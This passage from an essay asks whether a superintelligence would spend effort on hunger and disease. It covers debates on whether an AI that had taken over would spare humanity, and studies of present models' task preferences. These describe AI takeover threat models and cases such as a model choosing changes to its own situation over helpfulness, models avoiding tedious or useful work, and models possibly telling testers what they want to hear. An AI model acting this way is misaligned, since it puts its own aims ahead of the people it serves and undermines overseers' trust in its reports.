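The framework leaves open what counts as good. 80,000 Hours judges scale mainly by the effect on future generations and invites readers with other values to use another definition. In its scoring table, ending extreme poverty counts for roughly as much as cutting the risk of human extinction by 1 per cent, though 80,000 Hours calls such comparisons extremely uncertain. Bostrom would value the reduction in risk enormously more than ending poverty.

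### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives people forgo by delaying the settlement of other stars. He assumes that our supercluster of galaxies has 10 trillion stars and that 10 billion people could live around each, so 10²³ people could be alive at once. Each second of delay would then mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

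Bostrom nevertheless concludes that someone who wants the greatest total of human welfare should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can affect the date of expansion by decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years, 1 per cent of it is 10 million years. Lowering the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

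A system that counted lives in this way would give little priority to present hunger. Suppose it could feed everyone on Earth for a year with a billionth of that year's effort, and that this delayed expansion proportionally, by about a thirtieth of a second. On Bostrom's lower estimate, the delay would mean that about 300 billion possible people never lived. The system would feed people if that made a catastrophe less likely, as it well might if famine led to war, but not simply because they were hungry. This could happen even if its makers chose the goal out of concern for human welfare.

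Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the arithmetic. Someone who never comes into existence has lost nothing, and so has no complaint like the one a hungry child has against those who could have fed her. Bostrom considers a view of this kind, on which people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will exist. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it cuts existing lives short, by about 40 years on average. He puts that loss in the same "ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Choosing which to work on would not be easy, and much would depend on where one could help most.

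Bostrom adds that if people alive today have even a 1 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy the resources of other stars, they have a huge personal stake in both safety and speed, because delay could mean that many of them die of old age before the benefits arrive. This is no reason to neglect the hungry, since people who starve now would miss those benefits too.

Giving priority to existing people also has awkward results. Almost anything with large effects on the future changes who will be born, because different couples meet and children are conceived at different times. Bostrom notes that on this view such effects give no general moral reason to act. A system that followed the view strictly might feed everyone today by methods that would leave the soil useless in 200 years. The people living then would not have existed without those methods, so on this view the system would not have wronged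 them. Most people would still want it to care about them.

These disagreements are about how much weight each goal deserves, so greater skill at dividing effort would not settle them. But the goal of feeding living people can be fully met. A system could treat it as an obligation to meet first and use everything else for the future. The resulting loss to the future would seem large only to someone who counted trillions of possible people.

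### Where the model breaks down

The model treats the two problems as separate, although work on one often helps with the other. Peirce observed that when two kinds of knowledge are useful only in combination, both are worth pursuing further. A system might study a very hard problem in protein chemistry early because the answer would make a hundred diseases easier to treat. But if two discoveries would do the same job, each is worth less once somebody has the other.

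The smooth curve also suits vaccination better than mathematics, because half a vaccination campaign still protects many children, while half a proof may be worth nothing. In a post on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests a model in which a problem stays completely unsolved until effort reaches a threshold that nobody knows in advance. If even the threshold's order of magnitude is uncertain, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of success.

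Suppose that a conjecture might take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 units of effort, and that each doubling of effort is equally likely to bring the answer. Ten units would give a 25 per cent chance of solving it, against less than 10 per cent on the earlier curve. A thousand units would give only 75 per cent. A system that had 10 units and weighted the two goals equally would now spend about 4 on human needs and 6 on the conjecture. It would still meet 98 per cent of the needs, but it would start on the conjecture sooner, in case the answer took little effort.

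An optimiser would also learn as it worked. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies a solver who cannot tell whether a failure means a bad approach or a hard problem, and who must decide when to look for new approaches. The model above fixes the whole plan in advance. If its curve instead describes the chance of having found a proof, a system that could recognise success would stop once it found one. People with a weight of one millionth would then wait for 100 units of work on average, rather than 921, though they might wait for ever if no proof existed.

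The most serious doubt is whether a real system would have one stable set of weights. Thornley and MacAskill expect that AIs' preferences may be messy and depend on context. *AI agents have contextual utility functions*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that this is true of both present and future AI agents, and that it makes them less likely to pursue a single aim obsessively. A system might put full effort into a proof for a mathematician in the morning and into a hospital's staffing problem in the afternoon, without comparing the two. Its division of effort would then depend on the requests it received and who made them.

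People get by without giving their goals consistent weights, and current AI models sometimes reverse a choice when someone rewords it. A superintelligence might become more consistent, because a system that keeps reversing its choices wastes effort. But there are many consistent ways to value people and theorems, and some of them give people very little weight.

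## Whether it would spare a small share for people

Feeding everyone on Earth and treating their diseases would take only a tiny fraction of the resources a superintelligence might eventually control, so some people hope it would do this even if it cared only slightly about humans.

### The price of keeping people alive

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, made a careful version of this argument in 2023 when commenting on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). The essay argued that an AI with no concern for people would destroy them, since it could harvest the energy in living things as well as in the Sun.

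Christiano thought Soares should have asked how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that its resources would increase by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because it could not expand its industry at full speed while keeping the Earth habitable. Christiano estimated that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. For an AI that expected to use the resources of other galaxies for ten billion years, a month is about one part in 120 billion of that time.

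He argued that most human societies would give up more than a trillionth of their resources for aims they hardly care about, such as respecting gods they doubt exist. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100. If sparing people took that small a share of an AI's resources, even a tiny preference for keeping them alive would outweigh what the AI could gain by killing them.

Christiano thinks an AI might well want to spare a small share of its resources for people. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, and he thinks they would collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Nobody designed humans to be kind to weaker creatures, and AI systems have arguably had more of a push towards kindness, because developers train them to imitate human writing and then reward them for behaviour that people like. He also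 expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and the more separate things it wants, the better the chance that one of them favours people.

Yudkowsky has answered that human kindness came from a series of accidents, such as people needing to trade favours and understanding one another through empathy. He thinks an AI trained by present methods would almost certainly not end up kind in the same way. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, since a mind that lacked some of them could still have others. He was more persuaded by a different reason to doubt that AI would be kind. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to work out when it didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, it would eventually disappear.

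The human example is also less encouraging than it sounds. People spend some money protecting animals and far more raising them for slaughter, so real but small concern for a weaker species can coexist with treatment that the species would hate.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, mostly because AIs might fight one another or need to kill people to win. An AI at war may be unable to delay by a month to spare people, however large the universe is.

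### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), attacked a cruder form of the hope, that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is large. He imagined it surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. He pointed out that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, does not give people $77 just because they ask, though that is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

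The figures are right. The Earth catches the light that would pass through a disc of its own radius *R*, while at the Earth's distance *D* the Sun's light has spread over a sphere. The Earth's share is therefore

π*R*²/(4π*D*²) = (*R*/2*D*)².

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of $170 billion is about $77.

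Feeding people would take far less sunlight than lighting the whole planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Even if crops turned only 1 per cent of the light into food, the farms would need about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is less than four cents.

But even a small gap in its collectors would leave the superintelligence with slightly less of everything else it wants, so it will leave one only if it wants something the gap provides. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault gave away all his money at random, $77 at a time, he would pay for fewer than three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that.

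Readers objected that Arnault was a poor example because he does give to charity. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader pointed out that giving $77 to everyone alive would cost far more than Arnault has, while the superintelligence would need to spare only one Earth. People would also be asking to keep sunlight they already had, which may be easier to grant than a gift.

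These complaints about the analogy are fair, but Arnault's donations are poor evidence about machines because he is human. Others besides humans might also want a share of a superintelligence's resources. One commenter imagined the system explaining that if it spared an Earth for humans, every earlier AI model would want one too.

Christiano's argument includes a motive for sparing people, so Yudkowsky's essay does not refute it. They disagree about how likely that motive is. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. They don't claim to be certain, but in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone.

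### From slight concern to a slight share

A system that gives people a small weight may still spend nothing on them if it also has an endless goal, such as computing pi. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared this to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and so buys only peaches when both cost the same. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cared slightly about people might prefer to keep the galaxy.

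In the reply, "slight concern" meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however rich one becomes. Most people have this concern. They would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy, even if they could think of excellent uses for it. An AI that judged only the final arrangement of matter would lack this concern, because it would see no reason to favour the people already using that matter.

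Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives perhaps an 85 per cent chance that an AI which had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It still estimates that about half of all people would die, many of them during the takeover itself. These are guesses on a topic the post calls very speculative. One reader who found the general reasoning sensible put the chance of such a motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

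An AI with only a very weak motive to spare people might also save them without saving the Earth. Redwood Research thinks that preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, while keeping people only as software copies of their brains might take a trillionth. Such an AI could therefore boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, or scan their brains. People who existed only as software would not go hungry, but few of them would have chosen to end hunger that way.

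An AI that meant to help might also never get round to it. Redwood Research observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out small priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their other work. The persistence of hunger suggests how little good intentions can achieve. Hardly anyone wants people to go hungry, and estimates of the extra spending needed to end hunger run to tens of billions of dollars a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the world's income.

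### Concern for something like people

Soares makes a different objection, that an AI could care about something like people without helping the people who exist. He thinks it moderately likely that a superintelligence would care a tiny bit about something like people, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he counts as killing the originals. People who decided to preserve nature might likewise change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that liked talking with people might prefer to manufacture better conversationalists.

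Even an AI that cared about what existing people wanted could serve them badly. Soares imagines one that grants people wishes, and only the most careful people use their wishes in ways that leave them alive and well. It is also unclear what such an AI should do for a baby, who can't yet want most of what it will later need. He thinks few of the many ways to care about weaker beings' preferences lead to a future those beings would have chosen at the start.

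Christiano answered that ordinary kindness does not go wrong so easily. When people try to help other creatures and find that the creatures hate it, they usually try something else. An AI would not need a complete theory of human welfare to learn that people do not want to be killed. He asked Soares to picture a weaker species meeting humans who cared about it a little and had no reason to harm it. He thought normal people would ask the creatures what they wanted, and would not impose something the creatures considered as bad as death.

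Christiano seems to have the stronger argument on disease and hunger. Nearly everyone who is starving wants food, and nearly everyone with malaria wants to be cured, so an AI that paid attention to what people asked for would be very unlikely to get this wrong. Soares's worry is more persuasive about whatever the AI did next. He shifted his position slightly during the exchange, allowing at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI with arbitrary goals would keep the people who already exist and warp them in some direction it preferred.

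Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that concern for existing people would survive long reflection. A mind might eventually ask why they should matter more than the better ones it could create. Christiano did not believe that humans, given time to think, would abandon 99 per cent of their kindness to existing beings. Neither could test this.

To end hunger, a superintelligence would also have to act on its concern for people. If it showed its respect only by staying out of their way, they would keep their planet, but it would do nothing about famine or disease.

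### Work in exchange for food

A superintelligence with no concern for people might still feed them in return for work. The usual argument relies on comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

| | Batteries made in an hour | Panels cleaned in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
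| Superintelligence | 100 | 200 |
| Village | 1 | 10 |

The superintelligence would take three minutes to clean ten panels, and could make five batteries in that time. The village would take an hour to clean them, and could make one battery in that time. If the superintelligence pays the village two batteries to clean the panels, the village earns twice what it could have made for itself in that hour. The superintelligence needs only 72 seconds to make two batteries, so it saves 108 seconds.

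It won't pay more than five batteries for an hour of the villagers' work, though, because above that price it would do better to clean the panels itself. If the villagers need to earn six batteries an hour to buy enough food, they will gain from the trade but still go hungry. If the superintelligence then learns to clean panels twice as fast, the most it will pay falls to two and a half batteries.

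*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that no law of economics keeps wages above any particular level, and that people may need income from something other than work. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues more hopefully that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and that new technology could make people more productive. Its author still agreed with a reader that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that they will earn enough to eat.

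The table also gives the superintelligence a fixed number of hours. The economics writer Noah Smith expects some bottleneck, such as chip manufacturing, to keep AI labour scarce, which would leave work for people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* doubts that this reasoning extends to a world where AIs are better at everything. *What about the horses*, a reply to another defence of human wages, objects that the money that keeps a human worker alive could instead pay for an AI that did the job much better. A person who runs on 100 watts uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If a machine could do the same day's work on 0.1 kilowatt-hours, an employer would have no reason to pay a person more than the price of that energy, and the person would need 24 times as much just to stay alive.

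Trade could end hunger only if people's work still earned them enough to live on. Even then, small children and the seriously ill would have nothing to sell, so someone would have to share with them.

### Whether the stronger side would trade at all

Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than not trading, but it does not account for robbery. The village in the table can always make its own batteries, so trade never leaves it worse off than working alone, provided it keeps its land and sunlight. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas did not always find trade with the inhabitants more profitable than taking their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that the theory predicts gains for both sides only under certain conditions, which are unlikely to hold between people and a superintelligence. A commenter there added that if people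 could produce more with their sunlight than a superintelligence could, the superintelligence could probably force them to.

In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a contributor argued that AIs would probably compromise with people, because war is usually more wasteful and riskier than a bargain between well-informed parties. Suppose the two sides dispute something worth 100, the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI can then expect 50 from a war and people 30, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives the AI between 50 and 70.

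If people's chance of winning fell to one in a million and the AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, they could bargain for only about a millionth of the available resources. That might still be plenty, since a millionth of the Sun's output is more than 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But the AI would have little reason to keep giving people that share once they had lost even their small chance of winning. Bargaining would help the hungry only if people struck a deal while they still had some power and found a way to make it last. They would then have to use their share to help the hungry, which they do not reliably do with what they have now.

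### Caution about other powerful agents

A superintelligence that had nothing to fear from people might still spare them in case it one day met an alien civilisation, or an AI built by one, that judged it by how it had treated its makers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared people to an inherited work of art that costs perhaps a dollar a year to store, with a small chance that a collector will eventually pay much more for it.

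The AI also could not be sure that its victory was real. Christiano suggests that people who wanted to survive might simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and offer them resources for behaving kindly. Suppose an AI sees one chance in a million that it is in such a test, and sparing people would mean giving up a billionth of everything it could otherwise gain. It should spare them if the reward is worth more than a thousandth of that total. The testers could offer that much only if they had kept control of a great deal themselves.

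This route is weak because nobody knows who the other agents are or what they want. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case he exists. That argument ignores the many possible gods who want different things. Having several superintelligences would not be enough to secure people a share either. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a coalition that had already divided the available resources would not want to divide them again with newcomers.

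The buyers might not want people to go on living as they do now. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and some aliens might prefer a perfect frozen specimen to a civilisation that had spent a million years in a reserve. A collector who wanted an authentic record of early twenty-first-century humanity might prefer people who still had diseases such as malaria. This route would end disease and hunger only if the buyers wanted people to be alive and well and could check that they were.

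## What present AI systems choose when they can choose their work

Researchers can offer present AI models two tasks and see which one they pick, but they cannot run this test on a superintelligence. In this research, a task preference is a model's stable tendency to choose one kind of task over another. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

### How researchers measure a task preference

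The simplest method is to ask a model which task it prefers. A model that says it would rather design a water pump than prove a lemma has stated a preference, but it won't have to do either. To measure revealed preferences, researchers make the model carry out the task it picks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) compares this to economics experiments in which participants do best by choosing what they really want. The comparison is a little generous, because the model gives up only the chance to do the other task, whereas a shopper who buys the wrong coat has less money afterwards.

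A single choice reveals little, so researchers collect many and fit a score to each task, much as chess federations rate players. If tasks A and B have scores *R*(A) and *R*(B), the model picks A with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A))/400)).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 200 points gives 76 per cent, and a lead of 600 gives 97 per cent.

Models can also choose for reasons unrelated to the tasks. When Wang and colleagues offered Meta's Llama 3.3 70B pairs of professional tasks, it favoured whichever came first by odds of 257 to 1. They therefore randomised the order and estimated this bias separately.

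### What Anthropic's models choose

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a test with 3,600 tasks written by a language model. Of the tasks, 3,170 imitated real user requests, and the other 430 covered unusual cases, such as harmful requests and invitations to explore a topic of the model's own choosing. Anthropic gave each model tested pairs of tasks and asked it to complete the one it preferred. A language model also rated every task on seven scales, including difficulty, which ran from 0 for looking up a one-word answer to 10 for research.

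The best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the only model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency. *Task Preferences*, an outside summary, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview's correlation with difficulty was roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If that estimate is right, difficulty accounts for between 16 and 36 per cent of the variation in its scores.

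The correlation with difficulty also appears to rise as models become more capable, which gives some support to the view that great minds are drawn to hard problems. But Anthropic interprets the correlation as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. Most of the tasks were everyday requests, and the difficult ones also tended to be novel and complex. A preference for debugging a program over looking up a capital city does not necessarily extend to open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis.

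In one of Mythos Preview's favourite tasks, a worried owner wanted to understand an old dog's blood tests before calling the vet. In another, a drug company employee had evidence that an executive was hiding problems in a trial. In a third, a small business owner had missed a loan deadline while in hospital. None of the favourites involved a famous conjecture. The least preferred tasks included sabotaging a customer's car and smearing a religious minority. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, liked mathematics, but Anthropic's example is proving that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago.

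Mythos Preview also favored tasks that involved inventing languages. When Anthropic varied these tasks, the preference was just as strong for constructing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology, but much weaker for writing a simple vocabulary list. The preference therefore seems to be for novelty and complexity, whatever the subject. Like Schmidhuber's curious agent, a model with this preference might prefer designing an HIV vaccine to planning its delivery.

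Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, shows a similar mixture. Mythos 5's top tasks included writing a scene in which a video game's villain talks instead of fighting, repairing a web page before a client saw it the next morning, and answering a thesis student's question about which networks can be coloured under a certain rule. The student's question is hard because it belongs to the same family of problems as the travelling salesman problem. Anthropic says Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May.

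A reader of the card reports that Mythos 5 preferred difficult and beneficial tasks more strongly than any other model tested, though its preference weakened for the hardest tasks. The same reader had seen no such pattern in Opus 4.8. If both observations are right, the preference does not grow steadily from one release to the next. The weaker preference for the hardest tasks would also suggest that Mythos 5 favors demanding work rather than the hardest work available.

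Anthropic also tested whether models would put their own circumstances ahead of being useful. Mythos 5 had to choose between changes to its own situation, such as being consulted about its training, and changes that would make it more helpful. When the gains in helpfulness were largest, it chose the change to its own situation 9 per cent of the time if only the current copy of the model was affected, and 24 per cent if all copies were. In 73 per cent of the responses that favoured its own situation, it argued that the change would benefit users. These results give little sign that the model would sacrifice people for its own aims. But they are stated preferences, and a system willing to do so would have good reason to give the same answers.

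### Tedious work

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers in three experiments. In the first, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then did the one it chose. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The three creative tasks included writing crossword clues and inventing joke meanings for acronyms. The longer version always had twice as many items as the shorter one, up to 160 against 80 for most tasks.

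Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of output, to test whether models were only avoiding longer output. If so, the models would have chosen the shorter version equally often for both kinds of task, but they usually chose it more often when the work was tedious.

The difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering. Among nine that do not, it was 0.58, which could be chance in such a small group. The more capable reasoning models also chose longer creative tasks more often, so they were not just saving effort.

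This matters for disease and hunger because much of the work is repetitive. A vaccination programme has to check temperature records for every cold box and keep lists of children in order. These jobs are very close to two of the three tedious tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that a machine does not need boredom, but training has produced models that choose somewhat as a bored person would. A system that allocated its own effort this way might work hard at the start of a vaccination campaign and neglect the last few hundred villages.

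However, the Roman numeral conversions served no purpose, so choosing 80 of them over 160 was sensible. The experiment doesn't show what a model would do if the longer list protected more children. The models also completed the lists they chose. Wang and colleagues cite work by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to improve models' work by appealing to their preferences and found no reliable effect. A model's preference between two tasks may therefore have little influence on how well it does the job it is given.

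The source of the aversion is also unclear. Wang and colleagues think no one intended it, since developers make money from models that do dull work. It may come from the human writing that models learn from, which is full of complaints about dull work. Wang and colleagues could not check this because they did not have access to the versions of the models that existed before developers turned them into assistants.

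### Questions, jobs and free time

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. Other things being equal, a model would pick a question with high potential for a helpful answer over one with low potential about 76 per cent of the time. It would pick a question whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear only about 14 per cent of the time. Avoiding such questions could be a handicap in medicine and famine relief, where someone may have to tell a minister that a favourite programme is not working.

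Wang and colleagues let each model write whatever it wanted, then composed questions that would prompt similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these questions, which tended to invite reflection on abstract topics, to any category of real question.

The third experiment used professional tasks from GDPval, a test that OpenAI compiled. The models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. Health care ranked near the middle, along with manufacturing. In GDPval, health care means the work of nurses, managers and medical secretaries, so the result does not show how much the models would like to search for cures. The models agreed less about jobs than about questions: the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for economic sectors and 0.79 for types of question.

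Wang and colleagues also gave each model free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run the Game of Life, a simple simulation popular with mathematicians since 1970. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. These are hobbies of people who like mathematics and science, not attempts to solve open problems. However, the sessions lasted at most ten turns, too few for serious work on an open problem or hunger.

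### Who benefits from the task

The tedious tasks helped nobody in particular, and a model might choose differently if they did. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) varied who would benefit. The researchers further trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on invented documents about why people use AI assistants. One copy was trained on documents in which most users want to help others, another on documents in which most want to exploit others, and two more on documents describing less extreme motives. Each copy then chose between tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody, and carried out the task it chose.

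The original model preferred helping the user to helping a third party by a margin of 1.57, but the margin was only 0.15 in the copy that was given text about exploitative users. If these figures are log-odds, as such scores usually are, the original would choose the user's task about 83 per cent of the time and the altered copy about 54 per cent. The pattern was less clear when Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo.

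A model's preference for helping its users does little for hungry people, who are usually third parties. An aid official might ask a model to plan food deliveries, but most of the people who need the food will never send it a request. If the model put the official's convenience first, it might write an elegant report for headquarters and leave the delivery schedule for later.

Kumar and colleagues compared beneficiaries, so their comparison does not show whether benefit to a person outweighs tedium. Someone could test this fairly easily by repeating the temperature experiment with readings from a clinic's refrigerator and telling the model that the clinic would throw away any vaccine whose record nobody had checked.

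### Whether one set of preferences lies behind the choices

A model's preferences also depend on the persona it adopts. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted scores to the choices two open models made from a pool of 6,000 tasks. They then prompted the models to adopt other personas. An evil persona's scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the ordinary assistant's, so its preferences were almost unrelated to the assistant's rather than opposite. Even a small instruction such as "you adore cheese" changed which tasks a model chose.

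Gilg and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that predicted their choices. In Google's Gemma 3, they strengthened this pattern while the model read one task and weakened it while the model read the other. The model chose a given task about 1 per cent or about 99 per cent of the time, depending on whether they had strengthened or weakened the pattern for that task.

What a present model chooses, then, may vary with the prompt. A model told that it is a relief coordinator would probably choose differently than if it were told that it is a number theorist. This supports the view that the makers decide, at least while they control the prompts and the model's internal workings. Anyone else who gained that control could also decide.

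Even with the same prompt, a single scale may not describe a model's choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A single ranking with random errors can produce some cycles by chance, but in nearly every case they found more inconsistency than it could explain. They suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses these three equally often:

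| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking 1 | Proof | Story | Water filter |
| Ranking 2 | Story | Water filter | Proof |
| Ranking 3 | Water filter | Proof | Story |

It will then choose the proof over the story, the story over the filter, and the filter over the proof, each two times out of three, so it has no overall favourite.

Chawla and colleagues had seven models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, but did not test choices between tasks. The number of rankings needed varied widely by model and subject. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 needed nearly five for the dilemmas.

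More capable models seem to be more consistent. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between a model's capability and how often its choices between questions formed cycles. Their evidence for professional tasks is weaker. After they left out models with a strong bias towards the first or second option, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. If the trend continues, a superintelligence's weights might be closer to the stable ones assumed in the model of an optimiser, but they could still be very different from those of its predecessors.

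### A hard, useless task against an easy, useful one

To learn whether a model would favour open problems over human needs, researchers would have to offer it a choice between a hard task that helps nobody and an easy one that helps somebody. None of these studies reports a systematic test of this kind. Anthropic found that models like both difficult and helpful tasks, but this doesn't show how much difficulty a model would give up to provide a given amount of help.

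Suppose each point of difficulty adds 20 to a task's score and each point of helpfulness adds 30, with both scales running from 0 to 10. These numbers are invented. A research problem of maximum difficulty and no helpfulness would score 200, and a trivial task of maximum helpfulness would score 300. The model would choose the helpful task 64 per cent of the time. If difficulty added 30 and helpfulness 20, it would choose the helpful task only 36 per cent of the time. In both cases, the model would prefer harder tasks and more helpful ones.

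The closest evidence is in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic asked the model to choose the more helpful task in each pair, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking of its preferences. Other wordings, such as asking which task was more enjoyable, gave correlations between 0.73 and 0.89 with the preference ranking. Mythos Preview therefore often preferred a different task from the one it judged more helpful.

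In one example, Mythos Preview chose to develop an art experience about how an animal senses the world rather than design a low-cost water filter. It acknowledged that the filter was more useful but found the art "genuinely captivating". Anthropic reports that the model frequently dismissed practical tasks as redundant or too obvious, once noting that the World Health Organization and Engineers Without Borders already offered excellent resources.

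The objection about existing resources is partly sensible. Good designs for water filters already exist, and another might add little, since many people without clean water lack money or a supplier rather than a design. But the art experience would not bring them water either. The example shows that a model can recognise the more useful task and still choose the other. It is only one pair, though, which Anthropic picked to illustrate a pattern, and the art project was not really a frontier problem.

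### From choosing a task to dividing effort

Developers shape these preferences. Anthropic directly trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so their preference for helpful and harmless tasks partly measures whether the training worked. Training with verifiable rewards may also explain some of the preference for technical work. People who expect developers to decide what a superintelligence works on can cite this as evidence that preferences respond to training. Those who expect it to follow its own goals can point to the aversion to tedium, which no developer is known to have wanted.

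Choosing a task in a chat is also very different from allocating resources. In ordinary use, people tell a model what to do, and a developer can assign one copy to proofs and another to clinic records. The tests measure which of two tasks a model picks first, not how it would divide a large budget as returns fell. A model that chose a proof over a vaccine 97 per cent of the time might still switch to vaccines after a thousand proofs, but none of the tests covers that situation.

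In one variation, Anthropic told Mythos Preview that other agents would complete whatever it left, which brought the choice slightly closer to a decision about allocation. A system that cared mainly about results would then have more freedom to choose the interesting task, because someone else would do the useful one. Yet Mythos Preview's preferences stayed close to those in the standard version. This suggests that the ranking may reflect which work the model prefers to do more than which work it thinks most needs doing.

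A trend across 20 models is a weak basis for predicting what a superintelligence would do, since it might differ from all of them. It would probably also recognise that it was being tested, and might give the answer its developers wanted. Wang and colleagues think this is a smaller problem for their experiments than for most, because it is unclear whether a developer would prefer a model to choose crossword clues or Roman numerals. That defence would not work for a choice between proving a useless theorem and helping a sick child, where almost any capable model could predict the preferred answer. A better test might give an agent a long queue of real jobs and a fixed amount of computing power, without mentioning preferences, and record which jobs it had not done when the computing power ran out.

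## Why AI solved famous mathematics before it ended a major disease

By the end of 2026, AI systems had produced answers to two of the most famous problems in mathematics, but no major disease had ended because of AI. The explanation lies in how developers train models and in what it takes to end disease and hunger. People who expect a great mind to prefer hard problems might see the order as early support for their view, but this explanation doesn't require such a preference.

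### The proofs of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. The company used 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that the search took 88 hours. OpenAI needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout the search, their combined working time was about a century.

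OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, which the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize permit. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force. Both had been using AI models on related problems before September, and reports differ on whether they accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says they did. Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026) reports that Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his drafts and was not making an accusation. OpenAI denied looking at particular users' data to solve the problem, but could not rule out that anonymised data had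 earlier improved its models.

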